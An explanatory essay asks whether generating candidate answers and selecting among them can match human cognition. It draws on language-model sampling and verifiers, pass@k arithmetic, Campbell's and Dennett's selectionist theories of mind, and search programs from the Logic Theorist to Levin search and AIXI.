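# Can generating candidate answers and selecting among them match human cognition?

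## What it means to think by generating answers and choosing among them

Generate-and-select is a way of solving problems in which one process proposes candidate answers and another keeps the best one, or the first that is good enough. Psychologists have used the idea to explain human thought since the nineteenth century, and programmers took it up in the early years of artificial intelligence. Researchers disagree about whether a design this simple could do everything a human mind does.

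A person deciding what to cook for dinner could make thousands of different things, but nobody considers them all. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues describe a two-part process. A few dishes come to mind, mostly ones that have been good in the past, and the person then considers how well each suits the evening. Steak might come to mind because it is usually a good choice, then be rejected because tonight's guest is vegetarian. People in their experiments typically recalled considering two to four options.

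A computer can also solve problems by generating answers and choosing among them. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 small programming problems, each with a handful of unit tests, which are automatic checks that run a program and compare its output with the right one. A language model called Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each. When the researchers drew 100 attempts per problem and kept one that passed the tests, it solved 77.5%.

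Both cases have a generator, which proposes candidates, and a selector, which scores, accepts or rejects them. For dinner, memory and habit generate the candidates and deliberation selects among them; for the programs, Codex-S generates and the unit tests select. A selector that judges whether a candidate is correct is called a verifier. Some verifiers are exact, such as a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Others are fallible, such as a second trained model that estimates how good an answer is. Unit tests fall between the two, because a wrong program can pass a handful of them.

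The results depend heavily on the quality of the selector. Chen and colleagues also chose among 100 programs without using the tests, by taking the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. This solved 44.5% of the problems. For about a third of the problems, at least one of the 100 programs worked, but this weaker selector chose one that didn't.

In its definition for engineers, *Large Language Models* (2026) describes a large language model as a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a passage continues, and that writes by making such predictions. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network gives every possible next token a probability. A program then samples a token (draws one at random according to those probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this randomness,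 the same question can get a different answer on each run, which makes a language model a convenient generator, since 100 runs produce 100 candidates. In reinforcement learning, a further kind of training, the model produces outputs, people or programs score them, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

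In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika in the journal *Dædalus*, Yann LeCun uses the name "generate-and-select" for systems that sample many token sequences and have a second network rate them. LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of relying on language models alone.

### When judging is easier than producing

The design helps when judging an answer is easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference the generator–verifier gap, and its size varies enormously from task to task. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, by contrast, takes about as much work as adding them. Some proposals are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but it would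 take years to find out whether the diet benefits people in general.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early discussion of the gap between generating and checking answers, uses two tasks from cryptography as examples. A hash is a short scrambled fingerprint of a piece of data. Computing one may involve no gap, while inverting one (finding data that has a given fingerprint) may involve a large gap, since a guess is quick to test but hard to get right. The paper also describes the gap as computational, because a generator can close it if allowed to keep trying until the checker accepts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues more generally that anyone who has a verifier also has a generator, because they can propose candidates and test each one, so the difference between the two is how much computation the search takes. Whether some cleverer method can always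 avoid that search is the P versus NP question, which is still open. All this assumes an exact check. Selecting with a verifier that only approximately judges quality raises the expected quality of the result but doesn't guarantee a good one.

Language models show a gap between recognising and producing answers even on plain facts. A model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this factual gap from the computational gap of puzzles and proofs, and from an aesthetic gap, as when people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose but could not write it. To find the cause of the factual gap, they trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the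 right answer before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answer collapsed, while the ability to recognise it declined more slowly.

That makes a language model seem well suited to selecting among its own answers, but the same experiments give a reason for caution. After the researchers changed an invented fact and retrained the models, the models generated the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. The measured gap also depends on which wrong answers the verifier has to reject. Davidson and colleagues note that, for the capital of France, "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London". A better generator's mistakes are presumably more often plausible ones like "London", which would make selection harder.

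### Three places where selection can happen

In a system built on a language model, selection can happen in a program around the model, during the model's training, or within a single train of thought. Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

The 100 Codex programs are a case of selection by a surrounding program, which draws candidates from the model and selects among them without changing the model's weights. The simplest version is best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one that the selector scores highest. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) classes this as parallel scaling and distinguishes it from hybrid methods, such as tree search, which extend several partial answers, filter them, and extend those that remain. Engineers call the surrounding program a harness when it also supplies the model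 with tools and feedback.

Selection in training changes the model itself. Noam Brown's lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026) give the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training sampled 16 outputs for each question. Reinforcement learning made the better outputs more likely and the worse ones less likely. After such training, the worse samples are gone, and the network more often produces a good answer on its first try. Someone who asks it one question and gets one reply sees no selection, although a great deal of selection during training shaped that reply.

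A reasoning model, which reinforcement learning has taught to write out a long train of thought before it answers, can also select as it goes. It may try an approach, run into a contradiction and switch to another, all in one continuous text. Zhang and colleagues call this internal scaling, because the trained model itself determines when to stop. One network both proposes and judges, and nobody can point to a separate selector. Describing the process as generate-and-select is therefore an interpretation of what the text seems to show, and a more debatable one than for a program that visibly discards 99 candidates out of 100.

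A system can combine all three. A harness may run a reasoning model many times and choose among the results, and much of that model's ability will already come from selection in training. The success of such a system is weak evidence that the outer loop helped unless someone has also run the model without that loop.

### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The strong claim is that a fixed generator and a simple selection loop are enough for human-level cognition. The weak claim is that selecting among candidates is a central part of it, but much of the ability comes from the generator, its training or other components.

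The strong form concerns only the surrounding program, and a distinction in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) helps mark its boundary. Best-of-N samples repeatedly from the same frozen weights and prompt, then picks one result, so the model could already produce everything in the winning answer. When the program instead checks a draft with an outside instrument, such as a test runner or a search index, and feeds the result into the next attempt, the model gains information it did not have before. In the Codex experiment, the tests chose among finished programs, and the model never received an error message. A harness that does send error messages back may be the better design, but its successes are weaker evidence for the strong form.

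"Simple" is best understood as describing the loop, which draws some candidates, scores them, and keeps one. The word doesn't fit the whole system, since the generator may be an enormous network that took long and expensive training. A simple loop can also use a lot of compute, because three lines of code can call the model a million times.

The weak form has a different problem: it is rather easy to satisfy, since nearly any trial-and-error process contains some selection. To give the claim content, we have to ask how much performance drops if we remove selection but keep the same generator, and how much it drops if we use a worse generator with the same selection.

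People can also disagree about what it would take to match human cognition. The easiest standard to apply is test scores. A stricter standard is competence across the full range of things people can do, and a system can meet the first without meeting the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged", since the systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

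Another standard is learning from little experience, as a person does when picking up a new card game in a few rounds. This standard is a problem for the strong form because a fixed generator keeps nothing from the answers the loop accepted in earlier runs. The program around it can save notes and put them into the next prompt, but that adds to the design.

Another standard is how long a system can work independently, and that time has grown quickly. Noam Brown says that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes, while the programs now built around models run for days or weeks. Duration alone is limited evidence of ability, since a system can run for a week and achieve little.

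All of these standards concern performance. A machine could meet every one without reaching its answers the way people do, and people might think by generating answers and selecting among them even if no machine that works this way ever matched their performance.

### What it costs to keep trying

How far a selection loop can take a given generator is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each try at a problem has the same chance p of being right, and that the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

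pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) states it for independent samples. The measure counts a problem as solved if a right answer is anywhere in the pile, whether or not anything can pick it out. An exact verifier turns all of that into solved problems. With a fallible one, pass@k is a ceiling.

The table shows the formula's results for four values of p. The values 0.17 and 0.005 are the chances that Chen and colleagues report for one of their Codex models on two example problems.

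| Chance that one try succeeds | Success within 100 tries | Success within 1,000 tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 0.005 | 39% | 99% | 139 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.000001 (one in a million) | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 693,000 |

If each independent try has a small probability p of success, it takes about 0.69/p tries to have an even chance of at least one success. A generator that is ten times likelier to succeed needs a tenth as many tries, so whether selection is practical depends on the quality of the generator. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observe in *Large Language Monkeys* that, with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence a nonzero probability would solve every problem. In practice the number of samples is limited, and the weak Pythia models they tested on a set of competitive programming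 problems produced no correct program in 10,000 tries per problem.

The formula holds for one problem at a time, and applying it to an average success rate greatly overestimates the benefit of more tries. Codex-S solved 37.7% of its problems on a single try. If that had been its chance on every problem, ten tries would have solved 99% of them, but 100 tries solved only 77.5%. On some problems its chance was close to zero, and another hundred tries would help very little. Changing the generator had a far larger effect. Chen and colleagues report that GPT models of comparable sizes, without the extra training on code, stayed near 0% on the same problems even with 100 tries.

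The generator's accuracy matters more when answers are long. If an answer has 20 steps that must all be right, a generator that gets each step right half the time will produce a correct answer about once in a million tries, and it needs about 727,000 tries for an even chance of producing at least one. A generator that gets each step right nine times in ten needs only six tries for the same chance.

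A selector that could judge each step as it came would also reduce the number of draws needed. Even the generator that is right half the time would need only about two draws per step, or 40 in all. Such selectors are hard to find because a correct step may not help solve the problem. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from the lines before it, but this doesn't show whether the line helps prove the theorem.

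## Theories of thought as trial and error, from Bain to Dennett

The Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain described learning by trial and error in the 1850s, before Charles Darwin had published the theory of natural selection. On Bain's account, a creature first moves by "spontaneous accident" and keeps up whatever movement happens to relieve a pain or bring a pleasure. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, quotes the passage and adds that Bain may have taken the idea from the German physiologist Johannes Müller. Bain's ideas also covered invention. According to Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, a family friend recommended Bain's book to Darwin while he was writing *On the Origin of Species*, and Darwin bought it but never read it.

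William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, made the connection with Darwin explicit in an 1880 essay on great men and their surroundings. He argued that new ideas start as accidental variations in an unstable brain, and that the outside world then confirms or refutes them.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought that much of the selection happens unconsciously. In a lecture of 1908, he recalled a sleepless night after black coffee, when ideas "rose in crowds" and collided until pairs of them locked together. He believed he had observed his unconscious mind at work, and that it normally makes such combinations without his awareness and passes only the few stable ones to his conscious mind for checking. In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) doubts the report because people tend to reconstruct their thinking when they describe it, and because one mathematician's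 memory of one night is weak evidence anyway. Still, Poincaré's interpretation suggests that the generator may do a good deal of selecting before the conscious selector has anything to judge.

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, studied trial and error by experiment. He shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open with a simple movement, such as pulling a loop. The cats scrambled about until they hit on the right movement, and over repeated trials they escaped faster. Thorndike generalised this result in his law of effect, which states that an action that brings satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation, and one that brings discomfort becomes less likely. The behaviourists, psychologists who tried to explain behaviour without appealing to inner mental states, built their theories of learning on this law.

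Karl Popper gave a similar account of science, in which researchers propose bold conjectures and then try to refute them. Surviving these tests doesn't make a theory certain, and a theory that no observation could refute isn't scientific. In science a bad idea can fail without harming the person who had it, a point that became important in Dennett's work.

### Campbell's theory and the meaning of "blind"

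The American psychologist Donald Campbell drew these ideas together in a 1960 paper, "Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes". His theory requires something to produce variations, a consistent process to select among them, and something to preserve the selected ones. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, describe the biological version, in which mutation produces the variations, the environment selects among them, and reproduction preserves those selected. In thinking, the variations are what Campbell called thought trials. A person judges them against some standard and remembers those that pass. Best-of-N sampling meets the preservation requirement only weakly, since it leaves the generator unchanged.

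Campbell called a trial blind if its chance of occurring doesn't depend on whether it will turn out to be right. Blind trials need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind because the order doesn't depend on where the aircraft are. Campbell did not count a trial as blind if it used the direction of the previous trial's error to correct it. Where a creature does seem to correct itself in this way, he thought a blind search must be going on at some other level. Simonton complains that Campbell offered examples and suggested criteria instead of a definition, and reports that Campbell later tried the word "unjustified" in place of "blind".

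Campbell insisted on blindness for a logical reason. Someone who already knows which step will work is using existing knowledge, so anyone going beyond that knowledge has to try things without being able to aim at the answer. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell's conclusion that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko warns that if "new knowledge" just means knowledge that nobody could have aimed at, this conclusion is true by definition and no observation could count against it, but he thinks selectionists can also state the theory in a testable form. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), a paper Bickhard finished after Campbell's death, claims more cautiously that variation and selection is in general the best explanation of how a system comes to fit some criterion.

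Campbell allowed for many shortcuts that reduce the need for blind trial and error, which he called vicarious selection. For example, evolution has given animals a liking for things that generally help them survive, so pleasure can stand in for survival as the test of an action. Callebaut and Riedl (1997), in *Evolution and Cognition*, suggest that his hierarchy of stand-in selectors may be his most important contribution. *The Organization of Knowledge* (online 2022) objects that Campbell never explained what makes something a stand-in. It argues that the explanation lies in how the stand-in regulates a creature's behaviour and internal state, and that a theory framed only in terms of selection can't describe such organisation.

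### The dispute over whether creative ideas are blind

Good thinkers don't seem to guess blindly. Stein and Lipton note that an astronomer who needs a new hypothesis usually thinks of one about asteroids rather than something unrelated to astronomy. Their first answer is that some of this guidance is an illusion. A scientist may have tried many bad ideas unconsciously, or forgotten them, or found the right one by luck and made up the reasons afterwards. They admit that this can't explain all of the guidance, since nobody could produce a theory as complex as Kepler's laws in one lucky guess.

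Their second answer compares expert rules of thumb to the half-formed wing of a bird's ancestor. A half-wing was no use for flying, but it may have helped to trap insects, and it could later evolve into a full wing. Similarly, a chemist puzzled by one compound looks first at how similar compounds behave, because doing so worked before. Her guesses are guided, but most of the rules guiding them survived from earlier blind trials. Francis Heylighen's *The Principle of Blind Variation* (Principia Cybernetica, 1991) extends the point to every case in which variation favours good candidates.

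This may well be right about where expertise comes from. It also changes what the theory claims about thinking, because the chemist may now consider only two or three promising ideas, and the blind trials may have happened years earlier, during her education.

Simonton, a psychologist and the most prolific defender of Campbell's theory, concedes that he did it some harm. He called the theory Darwinian and treated blind variations as random, though Campbell had done neither. He also applied it to whole creative works, whereas Campbell had written about single thoughts. These changes drew much of the criticism. The psychologist Robert Sternberg compared the theory to a conventional religious faith, and others, including Robert Weisberg and Liane Gabora, objected to treating creativity as Darwinian at all. Many opponents held that creative ideas are "sighted", meaning guided or directed, but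 Simonton thinks they did not define the word. His earlier paper, *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), suggests that the long stalemate may have arisen because both sides failed to define creativity and blindness.

The definitions he now proposes use three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the initial probability that the idea comes to mind, u is how useful it proves, and v is how far the person knew its usefulness in advance. Blindness is greatest when v is zero. Creativity and sightedness are then

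creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = p × u × v

so that a creative idea has to be original, useful and surprising to the person who has it. The first three rows of the table are Simonton's own cases, and the last two apply his formulas to a rare and excellent idea.

| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity | Sightedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine solution, such as using the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
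| Unusual idea backed by an informed hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Fairly obvious idea, half expected to work | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rare, excellent idea from someone with no inkling that it would work | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The same idea from an expert who was nearly sure | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

One merit of the scheme is that it treats blindness as a matter of degree. When James Watson was working out how the bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit, so his search was only partly blind, with about one chance in four for each combination.

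But in the last two rows, two people have the same rare and excellent idea, and the expert gets a tenth of the other's score because she foresaw that it would work. Much of the dispute is therefore settled by definition, and anyone who thinks such foresight is part of creativity will reject the formula. Simonton acknowledges that the theory now looks like a tautology, but maintains that it still yields falsifiable predictions. Observers can at least find out how well people foresee which of their ideas will succeed, and poets probably differ a great deal from engineers in this ability.

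### Dennett's argument from what a theory of intelligence must do

In "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", his October 1974 talk at M.I.T., Dennett bases his case for selection on what psychology has to explain, not on reports about creativity. Psychologists have to explain how people can know what they want and reason about how to get it, an ability that economists can take for granted. If psychologists explain a clever choice by a clever decision-maker inside the brain, they then have to explain that decision-maker too. The explanation eventually has to reach parts that have no intelligence.

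Darwin's theory meets a similar demand in biology. It explains well-designed organs by variations that nobody designed and an environment that has no purposes. The law of effect has the same form. A creature starts with many more or less arbitrary links between situations and responses, and reward mechanically strengthens the useful ones. Behaviourists clung to the law even though it couldn't account for all learning. Dennett has some sympathy with them because it was the only principle they had that didn't assume intelligence in order to explain it.

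In their version, a creature has to act before anything can reward the action, but people, and apparently monkeys, often think out what to do first. Dennett therefore supposes that some creatures have an "inner environment", which is simply something in the brain that selects among possible actions before the creature performs any of them. Mutation could have produced good, bad and useless inner selectors, and creatures with good ones would have learned faster and more safely. Learning might also improve the selector itself. The selector can respond only to physical features of the candidates, so for it to work, those features have to correlate reliably with the effects each candidate would have if the creature acted on it.

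Dennett took encouragement from artificial intelligence, where generate-and-test was already a standard technique. A programmer may divide a task among imaginary clerks whose jobs each take a fair amount of intelligence, then divide each job among less intelligent clerks, until the least intelligent only have to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. If the whole program then runs, it contains no unexplained intelligence.

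Dennett first presents selection as one way to explain intelligence without presupposing it, then argues that genuine learning always requires it. When a system learns, it acquires a new design. If a programmer supplied all the information in that design, the system didn't redesign itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system didn't learn either, just as a caterpillar doesn't learn to be a butterfly. Otherwise, something arbitrary contributes to the new design, either a chance event inside the system or an accident of what it encounters. Such contributions will improve the design more often than chance only if the system can use information it already has to reject some of them. This requires a generator and a tester, so Dennett concludes that all genuine learning involves both at some level.

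### How much the argument establishes

The argument shows that selection could explain intelligence without circularity. The further claim that learning always needs selection depends on a very broad definition of selection. A dart player whose throw lands a hand's breadth to the left of the target might aim the same distance further right on the next throw. The player has used the error to work out a correction and need not have considered any alternatives. Dennett could answer that the miss was an arbitrary input and that the player's existing habits determined what to learn from it. But if this counts as generating and testing, so does almost any response to evidence, and the term no longer distinguishes processes that produce several candidates and reject most of them.

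Dennett leaves open where in the mind selection happens and how often. Later researchers addressed these questions with theories of selection among neural circuits and experiments on the options that come to people's minds. Dennett also accepts the point made by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, that generate-and-test is weak unless the generator already favours plausible candidates. He traces that selectivity to earlier selection, either in evolution or in learning. So nobody can tell from a stroke of genius alone whether the invention happened at that moment. Einstein may have searched for his great insights as he thought, or they may have been delayed effects of his genes and upbringing.

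Dennett thinks it makes little difference which it was. But it matters a great deal for the strong claim, because in the second case the generator already had nearly all of the ability. Dennett does discuss how the work might be divided between generating and choosing, starting from the poet Paul Valéry's view that it takes two to invent anything, one to make combinations and the other to choose, and that genius belongs mostly to the chooser. Dennett accepts the division but not the ranking. Some people who supply ideas seldom offer a bad one, which leaves the chooser little to do, while others are so erratic that they need a strict editor.

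In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made a more hostile criticism. They agreed that natural selection and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's theory of conditioning have the same form, with a source of variation and an external filter, but they counted this against both. They argued that conditioning failed as a general theory of learning because it neglected how much learning depends on the structure of the learner's mind, and that natural selection likewise neglects how an organism's development limits the variants that can arise.

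They also raised a problem about properties that occur together. If a pigeon gets food for pecking a green triangle, the reward doesn't show whether it has learned to peck green things or triangles. An experimenter can find out by showing it a green circle. Evolution has no experimenter and no intentions, so in their view nothing determines which of two such properties it selected for.

Many philosophers of biology rejected this conclusion, because even when two properties always occur together, only one of them may be the cause. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green, they fall through because of their size, not their colour. Dennett had already addressed such puzzles in the 1980s by accepting some indeterminacy. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its pond are mostly flies. There may be no further fact about whether its eyes evolved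 to detect flies or dark specks, and biologists can explain how the frog feeds without one.

The puzzle is more serious for learning. After a pigeon is rewarded for a peck, what it does when it sees a green circle also depends on how it represents what it saw. A theory of learning therefore has to describe the learner's internal structure as well as the reward.

### Four kinds of creature

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett arranged these ways of selecting into a "Tower of Generate and Test". The creatures on its four floors differ in what they risk. If a berry is poisonous, Darwinian creatures that eat it die, and over generations the species comes to avoid it. A Skinnerian creature eats one, feels ill and doesn't eat another. A Popperian creature foresees the illness and leaves the berry alone, so that, in Popper's phrase, its hypotheses die in its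 stead. A Gregorian creature, which Dennett named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, has heard about the berry from someone else.

| Creature | What generates | What tests |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Genetic mutation | Survival and reproduction |
| Skinnerian | The creature's own varied actions | Reward and punishment in the outside world |
| Popperian | Possible actions, considered internally | An inner assessment of their consequences |
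| Gregorian | Possible actions and ideas, many of them learned from others | Inner assessment with borrowed tools such as language, building on tests that others have made |

Godfrey-Smith adds a floor between the first two for what he calls Humean creatures, after the philosopher David Hume. They learn by classical conditioning, as a dog does when it has often heard a bell before meals and comes to expect food when the bell rings. The dog learns which events go together without trying out actions and keeping the ones that are rewarded, so even an animal that couldn't tell good outcomes from bad could learn this way. A review of invertebrate learning by Perry, Barron and Cheng (2013) found classical conditioning in a very wide range of animals, including a worm with 302 neurons, and learning by reward in far fewer. The comparison is provisional, because researchers may have missed some cases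 and some doubt that the two kinds of learning are cleanly separate. If it holds, a very common kind of learning has no generate-and-test step of its own, and Dennett would have to look for one in the evolution that produced it.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that above the Skinnerian floor, the tower probably divides into branches. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to sizes they have never seen, which is a step towards abstraction. Causal reasoning is a separate branch. An animal that sees wind shake a branch and fruit fall might realise that it could shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a problem of this kind. The children realised what they could do, but the crows only repeated actions that had already brought a reward. Learning from others is another branch, and it occurs in many animals that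 are far from Popperian.

The two philosophers also disagree about which animals belong on the Popperian floor. Dennett sometimes includes any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter its actions before trying them, and so he counts fish. Godfrey-Smith replies that classical conditioning is enough for that kind of filtering. In his view, trial and error has moved inside the head only when an animal works out what would happen if it acted, and drops the action if the result looks bad. People can do this, and perhaps some other mammals and some birds can too. He suspects that this inner test is difficult to evolve because it may require an understanding of causes.

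## Search programs from the Logic Theorist to AlphaZero

When Dennett gave his talk in 1974, programmers had been writing generate-and-test programs for almost twenty years. One of the first was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw designed in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems in logic. Before it ran on a computer, Newell and Simon tested parts of it by hand, with family members and students acting as its components.

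The Logic Theorist worked mostly backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It searched the axioms and the theorems it had already proved for one that it could turn into the goal by substituting one expression for another. If it found none, it looked for a statement that implied the goal and tried to prove that statement instead. For example, it proved that if p implies not-p, then not-p is true. One of its axioms was that "A or A" implies A. Substituting not-p for A gives "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. The logic defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" means "p implies not-p", which completes the proof.

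In 1957 the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and one of its proofs was shorter than theirs. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, got a 1963 version running again from a printed listing and tried it on 23 theorems, with a limit on the effort it could spend on each. It proved 16, including that p implies not-not-p, but did not find a proof of the converse.

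The Logic Theorist had an exact selector, because a step either follows the rules of the logic or doesn't. The hard part was generating promising steps. Newell, Shaw and Simon compared it with a program that would write out every possible proof until it reached the right theorem, which would have been easy to build but far too slow to be useful. They called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys with typewriters would eventually produce every book in the museum.

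### The heuristic search hypothesis

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon drew their heuristic search hypothesis from two decades of such programs. The hypothesis is that computers and people solve problems "by generating and progressively modifying symbol structures" until they produce a solution. A symbol structure can be an equation, a chess position or an unfinished proof, and a heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens the search without guaranteeing success. In their account, stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones.

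Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A stupid generator would propose numbers for X and test each one. A better generator compares the equation with the form of the answer, "X = something", and detects that CX is on the wrong side. It subtracts CX and B from both sides, then divides by A − C. This is means-ends analysis, the main method of their General Problem Solver of 1957. The program finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then applies an operation that reduces it.

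The better generator never produces a wrong candidate, because the rules that a test would otherwise enforce are built into it. Newell and Simon still call the process search, although they admit that it involves no error. They use the word more broadly than usual, much as Dennett did with "selection", so the hypothesis covers both blind guessing and a method that goes straight to the answer.

Most problems lie between these extremes, and for them the number of candidates is a serious obstacle. If a generator proposes B continuations at every step, a tree D steps deep has B^D branches. An average chess position allows about 35 legal moves. The table shows how many sequences of half-moves (moves by one player) this produces, and how long a computer would need to examine them all at 200 million positions per second, roughly the top speed of IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

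| Half-moves ahead | Sequences of moves | Time at 200 million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | under a hundredth of a second |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 9 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 hours |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 160 days |
| 12 | 3.4 quintillion | 535 years |

Programs can skip much of this tree. Suppose one move keeps the game level, but the opponent can answer a second move by winning a piece. Once the program finds that answer, it can skip the opponent's other answers, because the second move is already worse than the first. Chess programs have used this rule, called alpha-beta pruning, since about 1958. If a program tries the best moves first, the rule roughly doubles the depth it can search in a given time, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth.

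Human experts search far less. Newell and Simon report that grandmasters seldom explore more than 100 branches, because they consider only a few moves in each position. With three moves per position, a tree of 12 half-moves has about 531,000 branches instead of 3.4 quintillion. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence, because a system searches a lot when it doesn't know enough to go directly towards the goal. From experience, they also thought brute-force search was a much less promising way to play good chess than it had once seemed.

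Chess also complicates the division between generator and selector. Any program can list the legal moves, and as Newell and Simon point out, the large tree of positions that follow is searched to evaluate those moves. Most of the search therefore belongs to the selector. A system could simply list the moves and take the best one, but still need an enormous amount of computation to identify it.

Sometimes a better description of the problem removes the need to search. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? A program could try every arrangement, but the colours of the squares show that the answer is no, because the two missing corners have the same colour and each domino covers one square of each colour. Newell and Simon suggest that a person who finds this argument may have searched among ways to represent the problem, but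 they admit that how people do this was largely unexplored.

### Searching through every possible program

In theory, a generator with no knowledge of the problem can still do very well if it has an exact verifier. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published such a method for inversion problems, which ask for an input that produces a given output, such as data with a given hash. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes the method as solving any inversion problem as quickly as the fastest program for it, apart from a multiplying factor.

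Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces the method with just two programs. If we don't know which of them will solve a problem sooner, we can run both, give each half of the computer's time, and stop when one produces the answer. This takes at most twice as long as the faster program would have taken alone. Levin's universal search does the same with all possible programs. Since there are infinitely many, it can't give them equal time, so a program that is l bits long gets a share of 2^−l. Each added bit halves the share. Many programs never stop, and others print nonsense, so the search checks every output and continues until one passes. If some program of length l solves the problem, then

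total time ≤ 2^l × (time the program takes + time to check its answer)

as Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states the bound.

This is the best argument in principle for the strong form of the claim. The bound applies to every program that solves the problem, including those nobody has thought of. The factor 2^l depends on the length of the program, not the size of the problem, so a simple loop with an exact check matches any specialized program apart from a constant factor.

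The constant is enormous. Suppose that the problem is solved by a 40-bit program, which takes up only as much space as a computer normally uses to store five letters, and that running it and checking its answer takes one millisecond. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, the search may need 1.1 trillion milliseconds, or about 35 years.

| Length of the program | Longest search, if running and checking take one millisecond |
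|---|---|
| 20 bits | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 35 years |
| 50 bits | 36,000 years |
| 80 bits | 38 trillion years |

The verifier also has to be quick and exact, which rules out most questions people face. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed more practical versions for some problems. According to Hutter's 2007 guide, these rely on a well-chosen programming language, a sequence of increasingly hard training problems, and the reuse of parts of earlier solutions, all of which give the generator some knowledge.

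*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) develops this last point, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the field. Someone who has solved related problems can describe a good program in fewer bits by reusing familiar parts, and each bit saved halves the search. If experience reduced the description from 40 bits to 20, the search would take 17 minutes instead of 35 years. Achille and Soatto prove that the largest possible speed-up, measured in doublings, equals the amount of information the training data share with the solution. They warn that a system with unlimited time can find every answer by brute force without learning anything, so they would measure intelligence by success per unit of time or computing.

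Hutter applied the same idea to action in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which introduced an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it has observed, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no computer can run AIXI, whichever universal computer is used to define it. Roughly, if a program could compute AIXI's predictions, an environment could run that program and do something AIXI hadn't predicted.

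*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's longer treatment, describes a version that a computer could run in principle. On each turn, the agent runs every program up to a set length for a set time and uses the output of the one with the highest estimate of its own reward. Only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their reward are eligible. The computation time per turn is again of the order of 2^l times the time limit, where l is the maximum program length in bits. With a 40-bit maximum and a millisecond per program, the agent would act about once in 35 years. Hutter compares the approach to typing monkeys. The agent will also choose a worse program over a better one if only the worse one has a high reward estimate that can be proved.

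### Two early objections: knowledge and "zeroing in"

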